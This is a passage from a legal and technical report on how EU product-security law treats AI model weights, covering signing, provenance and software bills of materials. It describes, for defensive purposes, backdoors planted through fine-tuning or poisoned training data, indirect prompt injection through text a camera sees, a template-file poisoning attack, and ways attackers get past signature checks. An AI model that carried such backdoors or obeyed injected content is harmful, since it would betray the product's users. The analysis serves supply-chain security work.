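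If the update is substantial, the camera counts as newly placed on the market and needs a new conformity assessment, which can focus on the changed parts. This particularly affects models of camera that were on sale before 11 December 2027. Under the draft, their manufacturers must be able to show, if an authority asks, that later updates were not substantial. The draft also says that a substantial update makes the CRA apply "in its entirety". However, Orrick reports that the final text does not require a manufacturer to bring the whole of an older product into compliance. A camera maker that retrains an old model in 2028 should therefore rely on the final text rather than the draft.

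### The AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act also gives duties to companies that modify general-purpose models, but the test is very different. Under an indicative threshold in the Commission's non-binding guidelines from July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification.

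Suppose the lab's model has two billion weights and took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The threshold is then 10²³ operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, a small unit of text or image. Tuning the model on 50 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 2 billion × 50 million = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The tuning firm would not become a provider under the AI Act, although it may be a manufacturer under the CRA.

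A company can calculate in advance whether it will cross the compute threshold, whereas the effect of fine-tuning on security is a matter of judgement. But the amount of computation is a poor guide to security. A company could add a backdoor with a few thousand examples and stay far below the threshold, or use an enormous amount of computation to improve a model's grammar without creating any new route for an attack. A company that fine-tunes models therefore can't use the result under one law to predict its duties under the other.

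### Models that stay on a server

The camera maker could make its cameras cheaper by leaving the model on a server and sending footage to it. Users would not receive the weights, but the CRA can still cover the server's work as a "remote data processing solution", which is legally part of the camera. SCHUTZWERK lists three conditions from the final guidance, all of which must hold:

1. The processing takes place at a distance. Orrick explains that this typically means outside the user's own environment, so a model on a computer in the camera owner's basement would not normally count as remote.
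2. Without the processing, the product could not perform one of its functions.
3. The manufacturer designed and developed the software, or somebody else did so under the manufacturer's responsibility.

The second condition covers minor functions as well as central ones. The wording in Article 3(2) is "one of its functions", and SCHUTZWERK confirms the broader reading, although DLA Piper, writing before the guidance appeared, referred to a product's "core functionality". If the camera lets its owner search old footage by typing "man with a red bag", and a remote model does the searching, the condition is met even though the camera can record without it. A manual alternative, such as looking through the footage by hand, does not automatically exclude the function.

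#### A model run by the manufacturer

If the camera maker trains the model, writes the program that runs it and operates the server, all three conditions hold, and the maker must secure the remote model as part of the camera and include it in the risk assessment. Renting servers from a cloud company doesn't change this, because the third condition depends on who developed the software, not who owns the machines.

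The duty does not cover the camera maker's entire network, because Recital 11 excludes measures for managing the risks to a manufacturer's information systems as a whole. According to Orrick, the guidance also excludes internal systems such as those for building software and distributing security updates. By analogy, the computers that train the model are probably outside the definition too. SCHUTZWERK, however, thinks a manufacturer's own update service probably is remote data processing. It is therefore uncertain whether the definition covers a server that sends new weights to cameras, and the camera maker would be wise to include it in the assessment.

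#### A model bought from an outside API

Suppose the camera sends footage to an AI company's general-purpose model through an API. This meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the AI company developed its software independently of the camera maker. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), a paper from a technology industry association, likewise excludes general-purpose cloud services that the provider did not develop specifically for the product. The AI company does not become a manufacturer under the CRA just because the camera depends on its model.

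The camera maker still has to consider the API. According to Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's guide, the draft guidance treats such an outside service much like a third-party component, so the manufacturer must assess the risk of integrating it and exercise due diligence. SCHUTZWERK describes the same approach in the final text.

A remote model is harder to check than a file because the camera maker can't compare a hash, scan the weights or keep a copy. CMS warns that an update by the provider can change a product's security assumptions overnight. The camera maker can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, and repeat its behavioural tests regularly. It also has to protect the camera against indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats content it is processing, such as text on a visitor's sign, as an instruction. Using a well-known provider does not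 remove that risk, because the risk arises from how the camera uses the model's answers.

If the provider replaces its model, the camera maker has probably not substantially modified the camera, because the API is not legally part of it. But Article 13(7) requires the camera maker to update its risk assessment where necessary. The outcome is a little odd, because a camera maker that replaces its own remote model has to assess whether the change is substantial, even if the camera's behaviour changes in the same way.

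#### Cases in between

Many companies download open weights and run them on their own servers. The third condition refers only to software, so it matters again whether weights are software. If they are data, the camera maker developed the relevant software by writing the program that uses them, and the service is part of the camera. If they are software, the camera maker could argue that the lab developed the most important part. That argument is weak, because almost every program includes components from other developers. If one such component were enough, the manufacturer would escape responsibility for nearly all its remote services.

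A custom model is easier to classify if the camera maker commissions it. Recital 11 covers software developed on the manufacturer's behalf, so a remote service the tuning firm built to the camera maker's specification would normally count as part of the camera.

The hardest case is a commercial model fine-tuned for one customer. Some AI companies fine-tune a model on examples the customer uploads, then run it on the AI company's servers. If the camera maker uses such a service, it shapes how the model behaves, but it does not develop the program that runs the model and may never see the weights. Under the wording of Article 3(2), the service probably still counts as an outside one, particularly if weights are data. A market surveillance authority might disagree if the AI company had built the service mainly for that camera.

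### Fines for manufacturers

The CRA's highest fines apply to breaches of the essential requirements and of Articles 13 and 14. They can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit would be €15 million for a camera maker with a turnover of €200 million, and €50 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion. Article 13 requires due diligence, so a manufacturer that uses a downloaded model carelessly can face a fine at this level.

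These are maximum amounts. Under Article 64 of the European Union's CRA, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the company has already paid fines for similar breaches, and the company's size. Microenterprises and small enterprises don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. An authority can impose a fine in addition to ordering a correction or a recall.

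The same maximum applies to an installer or supermarket that the CRA treats as a manufacturer. The camera maker can be fined for its own failings even if the flaw came from the lab's weights, and the CRA gives it no right to recover the money from the lab. It could agree by contract to share that cost with the tuning firm, but a camera maker that downloads free weights usually has to accept a licence that disclaims all liability.

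## Duties to protect the integrity of weights

A camera maker that is responsible for weights supplied by someone else needs to know that nobody has altered them. NIST's tasks PS.1 to PS.3 only recommend protecting the integrity of weights, but the CRA will require it for covered products from 11 December 2027.

### What Annex I protects

Point 2(f) of Annex I, Part I, of the European Union's regulation requires a product to protect the integrity of "data, personal or other, commands, programs and configuration". This list covers every label that people have proposed for weights. Weights are programs if they are software, and configuration if they are "configuration parameters", as in NIST's introduction. If they are neither, they are still data, since "personal or other" excludes no kind of data. The duty therefore applies to the model inside a camera however a court classifies it, and to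 weights on the manufacturer's server if the server's work is legally part of the camera.

The product must prevent changes "not authorised by the user". A warehouse owner who loads fine-tuned weights into their own cameras has authorised the change, so the camera maker does not have to block every model except its own. The product must also "report on corruptions", so a camera that kept running with damaged weights without reporting the damage would not comply.

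The CRA does not require a particular technique. The camera maker could put the weights in memory that nobody can rewrite, but then it could never repair the model, and point 2(c) requires products to allow security updates. A better method is for the camera to check the weights' digital signature whenever it starts or receives new weights.

Four other points in Part I mention only data or only configuration, so the label could matter there:

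| Point | Requirement | What follows from the label |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | A secure default configuration | If weights are configuration, the ones supplied with the camera must be secure by default |
| 2(e) | Confidentiality of data | If weights are data, the manufacturer has to consider encrypting them; the point does not mention programs |
| 2(g) | Processing only the data that the product needs | If weights are data, the manufacturer may have to justify a large general model in a camera that only detects people |
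| 2(m) | Easy, permanent removal of all data and settings | If weights are data, the user could literally demand removal of the model |

These differences are smaller in practice than the wording suggests. Points 2(g) and 2(m) are best read as protecting people's information. If a camera's model has learned its owner's face, the owner should be able to remove that information, whether the weights count as data or as a program.

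Point 2(e) is the most likely to cause a dispute. A camera maker that left a secret model unencrypted could argue that the model was a program and that point 2(e) covers only data. An authority could reply that a program on a disk is also stored data, though it would then have to explain why point 2(f) lists programs separately. The issue does not arise for open weights, which anyone can already download.

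If bare weights are software, point 2(f) also applies to a tensor file that a developer sells on its own. The file can't block changes, so its developer can at most help customers detect them.

### Hashes, manifests and signatures

The usual technique has four steps:

1. Hash: the developer runs each file through a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it.
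2. Manifest: the developer lists every file with its hash.
3. Signature: the developer uses a private key to sign the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list.
4. Verification: before loading the model, the user checks the signature, computes the hashes of their own copies and compares them with the manifest.

For example, a model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB. Its developer splits it into four 4 GB files and signs a manifest listing each file's hash. If someone then changes one of the model's 128 billion bits, the file containing that bit no longer matches the manifest, although the other three still do. Verification fails, and the loader should refuse the model.

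Changing one bit of a weight could have almost no effect or an enormous one. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. If a weight is 0.5, changing its last bit gives about 0.504, whereas changing the first bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The file's hash changes just as much in both cases, so comparing hashes shows that the file has changed but not whether the change matters.

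Hashes alone don't stop an attacker who controls the download page, because the attacker can replace a file and put its new hash in the manifest. The developer's signature would then no longer match the manifest, but the attacker could sign the new manifest with a different key, so the user also has to check whose key signed it. The attacker could also delete the signature. For this reason, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) argues that a strict verifier must refuse a model if the signature is missing or the check can't be completed.

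Kliukovkin also found that, on a rented server, hashing a 140 GB model during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time. Rereading the files to hash them after the download added 53 per cent, or about 20 minutes. The times depend on the disk, but they suggest that a model's size does not justify leaving it unchecked.

A check during download can't detect later changes to the model on the same server. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends verifying a model immediately after download and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) says the best time to verify depends partly on the overhead. For a large model on a slow disk, the second check brings back the delay that Kliukovkin's method avoids.

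### The OpenSSF Model Signing specification

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for these signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). One signature can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into units, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signature sits in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to alter or repackage the model.

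Ordinary software often reaches users as a single package that the developer can sign as a whole, but a model usually consists of several files, some of them very large. CoSAI warns that signing each file separately would complicate verification and could allow the files to become mismatched. An attacker might combine new weights with an old configuration file when both have valid signatures. A single signed manifest prevents this because it specifies which version of each file belongs in the set.

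Listing a hash for each file also lets a computer hash several files at once and lets a user check only the files they need. That helps when a hub offers the same model as both safetensors and pickle files. A separate signature file works with any model format, so nobody has to redesign each format to hold a signature.

OMS works with a company's existing certificates, with simple key pairs and with Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore avoids long-lived private keys, which attackers can steal and use to sign malicious files. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, a developer or training program proves its identity through an online account, then receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that accepts additions but no changes. A company can watch this log for models that a rogue employee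 has signed in its name.

However, a signature protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates and other wrapper files, which developers often add or edit after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs. A company whose contract requires suppliers to sign "model weights" could therefore receive a compliant model with an unprotected template. It would be safer for the contract to require signing "all files in the release".

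### Who signs models and who checks them

The chipmaker NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption, having signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* calls the company the first major model hub to do so. These signatures show who published a file, which may not be who trained it. One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. IBM also signs models in its Granite family, although its *Signature verification* page still describes the feature as experimental.

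Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face, the main public model hub, in 2025 or 2026. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face let developers sign changes to their repositories but had no stated policy on signing. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared model hubs and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures. The measures it lists are scans, for example for malware and dangerous pickle files. A scan can find harmful code in a file, but it doesn't show who made the file.

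Signing is far from universal in ordinary software too. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion commits (recorded changes to source code). *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65 per cent of about 400,000 GitHub commits that users had pushed themselves, excluding those that GitHub signs automatically. Neither figure measures how many finished programs have signatures, so the comparison with models is only rough.

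Signature checking seems to lag behind signing. Kliukovkin reported in July 2026 that developers had begun to sign models but that verification on the servers that download them was still manual. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructions describe a manual process. NVIDIA's software automatically compares checksums, which can detect a damaged download, but to check the signature, the user has to find the model's version tag, download the signature and a certificate separately, and run another program. Kliukovkin has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers, but the proposal was still under review.

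Despite these figures, a camera maker has no excuse for omitting the check. It controls the program that loads the model, so it can build the check into every camera without waiting for hubs or customers to change their habits.

### Compressed copies

Many people who download a model run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, rather than the file its developer signed. At about 4 bits per weight, the 16 GB model shrinks to between 4 and 5 GB. Someone other than the developer often makes the copy, and its hash doesn't match any hash in the original manifest.

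Whoever compresses a model's weights can sign the compressed copy, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy is faithful to the original. The signer could have added a backdoor during compression. To rule this out, a third party has to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether this was possible for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF models. None of the 198 with suitable files recorded enough information to meet their test. In particular, none fully recorded the environment in which the compression program was built. By contrast, over 96 per cent of packages in a version of Debian, a free operating system, were reproducible in continuous tests.

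The result of 0 out of 198 measures record-keeping, so it is less serious than it sounds. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that had published their inputs. The published descriptions alone were enough for only one file. After working out two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and the precision used for each part of the model, they recreated seven of the eight exactly on ordinary PC processors.

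Both details are easy to publish. In one test, fixing the compiler setting made the output identical on two types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. Until publishers record such details, a camera maker that needs a compressed model can avoid trusting a stranger's copy by downloading the signed original, compressing it and signing the result itself.

### What a valid signature cannot show

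A model poisoned before signing will still pass signature verification. If an attacker plants a backdoor through the tuning firm's training data, every hash still matches, because the firm produced and signed the file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise warns that poisoned training data may escape checks that examine only the model.

Point 2(f) of the CRA has much the same limit. It protects a product against unauthorised changes, and a backdoor that was in the camera from the start is not an unauthorised change. The camera maker's due diligence and the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities matter more in that case.

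Signatures also don't expire when a model becomes unsafe. If the tuning firm removes the backdoor and signs a corrected version, the old version still has a valid signature. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could supply the old file, or a different model from the same firm. The user should therefore check the model's name and version as well as the signer. A camera could also refuse any version older than the one it already has, unless its owner approves.

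An insider could alter a model after training ends but before the company publishes it, so CoSAI recommends signing the model as early as possible. It also suggests a further signed statement at publication. If the hashes in the two statements differ, the company knows that the model changed in between.

### Build provenance for training runs

Evidence about how a developer made a model could help where a signature on the finished file can't. For ordinary software, such evidence often follows Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification for protecting the process that turns source code into a program. A build service records what it did and signs the record. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record identifies the service and lists its instructions, parameters and environment, and hashes of the components it used.

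The SLSA levels reflect how far a user can trust the record. Level 0 provides no guarantees. Higher levels require build services that are harder to tamper with, so that a dishonest programmer can't easily forge the record.

The same idea works for training in principle. The record would list the training code, the settings, the starting weights and a hash of the data. *SLSA for Models*, a Sigstore project, generates such records on GitHub's and Google's cloud services. If somebody later finds a flaw in a training program, the records show which models came from it. But the project is, by its own description, a proof of concept, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for a training run that lasts weeks on thousands of processors.

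The main difficulty is confirming that the record of a training run is true. Training rarely produces the same weights twice, so users usually can't check the record by repeating the run. SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds, so a developer can still produce a signed record, but users then have to trust the service that wrote it. For a large model, that service may belong to the developer.

Most public models also lack the information that such a record would need. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1 per cent had a metadata tag naming their training datasets, and 29.6 per cent had one naming the model they started from. Some developers may give these details elsewhere, but even a tag gives only a name, which can't establish provenance without a hash of the exact data.

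Even a complete and accurate record would not prove that the data was clean. Sharif's proposal for signing training data and models, which is not an official standard, cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of various sizes. In a collection of a billion documents, that is one in four million. If the poisoned documents were already in the collection when it was hashed, the hash would still match. Investigators who later suspect a particular source can use the record to find out which models were trained on it.

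*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that links signed weights to signed training data, code and settings. It classifies weights as data rather than code but recommends signing both, so the label makes little difference to the protection. It also cautions that "trusted" in this system does not necessarily mean "secure".

### Whether a signature shows who is answerable

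Supporters of signing reasonably respond to the problem of poisoned models by pointing out that a signature identifies who vouched for a model, even though it may not prove that the model is safe. Under CoSAI's approach, which is based on this idea, the developer makes a signed claim and users decide whether they trust that developer. If the claim turns out to be false, users can stop trusting the developer's other models too. Google (2023) similarly argued that a tampered model would either fail verification or lead investigators back to the attacker.

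The reply is convincing when the signer is an established company. Suppose the camera maker finds a backdoor and the tuning firm denies having supplied it. Without a signature, each company could accuse the other. If the firm signed a manifest and the faulty file matches it, the firm can't plausibly blame the camera maker or the hub. If the file doesn't match, the firm has good evidence that somebody altered it later.

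However, CoSAI goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature helps a producer only if the fault arose after signing. If the file already contained a backdoor when the producer signed it, the signature is evidence against the producer because it ties the company to the faulty file.

Signatures provide much weaker accountability when the developer is unknown. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) accepts identities from Google, GitHub and Microsoft accounts, and anyone can open a new account under an invented name. An attacker could use one to sign a poisoned model and then abandon it. Investigators could trace the signature to an email address but not necessarily to a person. An attacker could also steal a real developer's account, in which case the signature would identify the wrong person until the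 developer noticed the entry in the public log.

Under the CRA, the camera maker stays responsible for its camera whoever signed the weights, and a lab does not become a manufacturer by signing weights it releases for free. The signature does identify the signer, which gives the camera maker evidence it could use in a contract claim against the tuning firm or to show an authority that it chose its model carefully. The camera maker should therefore keep the signature and manifest with its own copy of the weights, since the developer may later remove all three from the hub.

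## How software bills of materials list weights

A camera maker that keeps a signed copy of each model also needs to know which of its products contain that model. Software companies usually record this in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components. SBOM formats give every entry a type, so anyone who adds a weights file has to classify it, even though the law has not settled what weights are.

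### A separate type in CycloneDX

Two formats are widely used, according to CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). One is CycloneDX, from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The other is SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects.

CycloneDX 1.7 has 13 component types, including "library", "firmware" and "file". The type "machine-learning-model" is for models that learn from training data to make predictions or decisions without being explicitly programmed to do so, and "data" is for any "collection of discrete values that convey information".

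A bare tensor file arguably fits both definitions, but "machine-learning-model" is the more useful label because anyone searching a list for models will look for that type. According to the documentation of SBoM, a programming library for CycloneDX files, that type is also the only one that may include a model card, which describes a model's training, intended uses and limitations.

CycloneDX's component types do not match the legal categories. CrystalDoc.info's *CycloneDX::ComponentData* lists source code, configuration, dataset, definition and other as subtypes of "data". The European Commission counts source code as software under the Cyber Resilience Act, so an entry marked "data" can legally be software. Someone following NIST's phrase "configuration parameters" might enter weights as configuration, and a search for models would miss them.

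CycloneDX is also an official standard, published by Ecma International as ECMA-424. *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) names machine learning models separately from software and hardware components. The same sentence also names services and vulnerabilities, so it is probably a list of what the format can record and doesn't place models in a third category.

### A kind of software package in SPDX

SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, introduced AIPackage, a class for models. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* shows that AIPackage extends the format's class for software packages. An AIPackage therefore inherits the fields of an ordinary package, such as version and download address, and adds others, such as model type and energy consumption. A draft of the specification, OMG's *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, likewise describes the AI fields as additional metadata "based on software profile".

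SPDX formally classifies a model as a kind of software package. The class for datasets, DatasetPackage, has the same parent class, so a folder of photographs is also a software package. This inheritance is a sensible way to reuse existing fields, but it is poor evidence that weights are "computer code". The scope of the SPDX specification (2024) lists AI models and datasets separately from software composition.

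A buyer who wants these classes should name the version in the contract, because the international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, predates the class for models by three years.

### An entry for one model

Suppose the tuning firm fine-tunes the lab's SceneBase and publishes the result as an open-weight model called PorchVision. The invented entry below follows the structure of an example in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*. That example records the base model as an "ancestor" and refers to the training data in the model card.

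| Field | Content | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | machine-learning-model | Find every model in a product's list |
| Name and version | PorchVision 2.0 | Tell this release from earlier and later ones |
| Ancestor | SceneBase 1.4 | Check whether a flaw reported in the lab's model might affect this one |
| Dataset | Doorways-2026 | Find out whether the firm used data that later proved to be poisoned |
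| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Check the terms for selling a camera with the model inside |
| Hash (SHA-256) | 3b7e…c91a | Confirm that a copy is exactly the file in the entry |

A search for PorchVision's hash will miss compressed copies, but a search for models descended from SceneBase 1.4 will find them if whoever compressed the file recorded its ancestry. Fine-tuning can remove an ancestor's flaw or preserve it, so a match on ancestry is a reason to test a model but doesn't prove that it is unsafe.

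The accuracy of the dataset field depends on the information used to fill it. *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026) shows an entry that an OWASP tool generated for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The version, identifier and licence look usable, but the tool listed "for" and "an" as training datasets and "of Liability" as the model's technical limitation. It had apparently picked up stray words from the surrounding text. One entry can't show how often the tool makes such mistakes, but tools in general will struggle with the dataset field because few public models have a tag naming their training data.

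### Whether the CRA requires an entry

The CRA (European Union, 2024) defines an SBOM as a formal record that describes the components in a product's software and their supply chain relationships (Article 3(39)). Manufacturers must identify and document the vulnerabilities and components in their products, including by drawing up an SBOM in a commonly used and machine-readable format (Annex I, Part II, point 1). The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are normally the components the product uses directly.

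Whether the camera maker has to list its model also depends on whether weights are software. If they are, the model is a component, and it is a top-level dependency because the camera's program loads it directly. If they are data, the camera maker can leave a bare tensor file out of the SBOM without breaching point 1. An executable checkpoint probably belongs in the SBOM either way because it contains instructions.

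Even if weights are software, the minimum list omits a good deal. The camera maker might use a face-detection library that contains a small model. The library is a top-level dependency, but the model is one level down, so the camera maker may omit it. SceneBase and the training data aren't dependencies in the usual sense, because the camera loads only the tuned model. So the fields that would help most to trace a poisoned model remain voluntary.

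Customers may never see the SBOM. BSI (2024), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explained in slides on the agreed text that manufacturers must use the SBOM internally and give it to a market surveillance authority on request, but don't have to publish it. A warehouse owner who wants to know which model a camera contains should ask for that information in the contract.

The European Commission clarified in June that, for CRA purposes, SBOMs "are used only for vulnerability handling" (minutes of the *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products*, 2026). This is a good reason not to demand details such as a model's energy consumption, but SBOMs should still list the model itself, because a manufacturer that learns of a backdoor in particular weights has to find the products that contain them.

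Article 13(24) allows the Commission to specify the format and elements of the SBOM in an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. Participants at the June meeting asked about a "potential" act, but none is known to have followed by 5 December. An act could prescribe what to record about a model, but because it could not change the regulation's definition of a component, it might be unable to require an entry for weights that are only data.

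Respondents to ENISA's survey on SBOMs mainly asked for guidance, and the agency plans to publish a reference design, a sample implementation and help with choosing tools. None of these plans refers specifically to models.

The technical guideline on SBOMs, TR-03183-2 (BSI, 2023), is recommended rather than obligatory. Since September 2024, its required fields have included one for whether a file is executable. A manufacturer could use that field to distinguish a bare tensor file from an executable checkpoint, which would give a security team more information than a general label such as "software".

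### CISA's guidance and "non-code files"

CISA published its minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, including BSI. For each component, an SBOM should give the producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, a hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash. The guidance creates no new requirements and adds no fields specific to AI. A department of the European Commission contributed to the guidance, but it does not interpret EU law or bind the Commission.

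CISA's stated reason for applying the general list to AI systems is that "AI is software". A chatbot or a camera's detection program is plainly software as a whole, but that doesn't establish whether a separate file of numbers is too. The guidance also allows an SBOM to exclude "non-code files", although the SBOM may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. A supplier could therefore accept that its product is software but treat the tensor file as non-code and leave it out.

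According to CISA, a recipient of an SBOM should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. Recipients can't draw that conclusion about models if suppliers can omit them, which would undermine one of the main uses of an SBOM. A buyer can solve the problem by requiring an entry for every model, with missing details marked as unknown or withheld. CISA already recommends that distinction for all software, and it suits models well because a developer that has lost track of its training data poses a different problem from one that is keeping it secret.

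### The G7's elements for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list specifically for AI on 12 May. It supplements the general list and has 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole AI system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements for models and datasets are:

| Use | For each model | For each dataset |
|---|---|---|
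| Identifying it | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer | Name, identifier |
| Checking a copy | Hash value, hash algorithm | Hash |
| Tracing its origin | Description (including lineage), training properties | Provenance, dependency relationship |
| Understanding it | Properties, input-output properties | Description, content, statistical properties, sensitivity |
| Terms and further information | Licence, external references | Licence |

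The "Minimum Elements" list is "not mandatory", despite its title. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which are binding once they take effect. The law firm thinks the guidance could help companies meet some of those duties.

The G7 text describes weights inconsistently. It calls a model a "software component" and defines the model's hash as the hash of an "executable component artifact", then gives a hash of the weights as an example. Read literally, this makes weights executable. But CISA's list for ordinary software has nearly the same definition, so the drafters more likely reused a standard phrase without considering whether it fit a tensor file.

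*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, objects to vague fields and argues that a list of optional elements can hardly serve as a baseline. Buyers can adopt a voluntary list as their baseline, as CISA encourages them to do with its own, so the argument about baselines is not quite right. The objection to vague fields is stronger, because two suppliers could describe their "security controls" so differently that no program could compare the answers, and a company with hundreds of suppliers needs a program to do this.

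They propose a shorter starting list. For a model, it has the name, version, identifiers, hash or equivalent, licence, supplier, original developer, lineage and links to documentation. Listing the supplier separately from the original developer helps with open weights. If the camera maker downloads SceneBase from a hub, the hub is the supplier, but the lab that developed the model is the one to ask about a backdoor.

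Friedman and Leiserson think the original sources, country of origin and processing history of training data are harder to record consistently. Many of the largest developers also treat their training data as a trade secret, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep the fields in a standard and have suppliers record each gap as a "known unknown". This seems right, because a buyer can ask about a gap that is listed.

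### What studies have built and measured

Much of the research on "AI bills of materials" (AIBOMs) describes new formats rather than testing whether they make anyone safer. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group designed the AI and dataset fields in SPDX 3.0. By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, of whom 20 had attended more than six. It considered 103 fields and kept 36. It made only five compulsory for a model and six for a dataset, because it preferred a list that people would complete to one that covered everything.

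Rajbahadur and colleagues then checked the format in four ways. They compared it with laws and ethical standards, mapped it to six industry uses, interviewed ten practitioners, and tried it at a multinational company. In the company trial, the fields covered the company's ethical and legal checklists and could be used to generate parts of a model card. These checks are fair evidence that the format is practical, although members of the group that designed it also ran them. They don't show that an SBOM helps a company find a vulnerable model sooner, which is the purpose that matters under the CRA.

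*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with fields such as a hash of the model, the source of its training data and the settings used to run it. Software filled in these fields automatically while an analysis ran. The researchers tested the system on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, in a simulated secure research environment, and compared the system with manual record-keeping and an ordinary software bill of materials.

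They report 98.7 per cent reproducibility, 96.2 per cent precision in matching vulnerabilities and 63 per cent less manual oversight. The system looked up each software dependency, but not the weights, in public vulnerability databases, so the precision figure shows how reliably it matched libraries to their known flaws. Precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, so it does not show how many flaws the system missed.

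Another limitation is that the test model was built with XGBoost, which produces decision trees, and was not a neural network with billions of weights. Radanliev and colleagues also tried other kinds of model, including deep learning, but only to test whether the format and its automation could handle them. A study that planted a backdoor in a base model and measured how quickly companies found the models derived from it, with and without an SBOM, would provide more evidence about vulnerability handling.

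### Searching for flaws that no database lists

An SBOM is most useful when someone can compare it with a list of known flaws. In 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in Log4j, a logging component in millions of software systems. A company with good SBOMs could search them for the affected versions to find which of its products needed repair. This works because public databases link each flaw to the name and version of a component.

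No comparable database links known flaws to particular weights. A search for SceneBase 1.4 might return nothing even if researchers had published a paper about its backdoor. The G7's list includes a "Vulnerability referencing" element, a link to databases of known vulnerabilities in the model or system, but the link doesn't help if nobody has recorded the flaw. The G7's example is a link to the provider's own security repository, so a buyer may depend on the developer to report flaws in its own model.

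This is a strong objection to relying on automatic matching but a weaker one to listing models. If the lab emails its users about a backdoor in SceneBase 1.4, a camera maker with a complete list can find every affected camera in minutes. Without a list, the maker has to ask each development team what they downloaded, perhaps years earlier. The list also covers the loader and the libraries around the model, and the existing databases already work for those.

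A careful camera maker has already recorded each model's version and hash, so listing the model in a software bill of materials takes little extra work. The maker should list its models and the models they were derived from, even if weights end up classified as data. But it should not take a search with no matches as a sign that the weights are safe. A backdoor is part of how a model behaves, and Friedman and Leiserson point out that an AIBOM shows what a system is made from but can't fully capture its behaviour.

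## Vulnerability handling when the flaw is in the weights

A manufacturer may learn of a flaw in its model from a customer, a researcher or its own tests, even if it finds no match for the model in a vulnerability database. Its duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) then depend on whether the flaw is a vulnerability. Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product with digital elements that a cyber threat can exploit.

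The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) defines a vulnerability in terms of the product, not its software, so a flaw in the model inside a camera is a flaw in the camera whether the weights are software or data. The classification still matters for weights sold on their own, because if they are not a product, the CRA does not require the developer to fix them.

### Four kinds of flaw

Suppose the camera maker uses PorchVision 2.0, the tuning firm's model. Four quite different things could go wrong:

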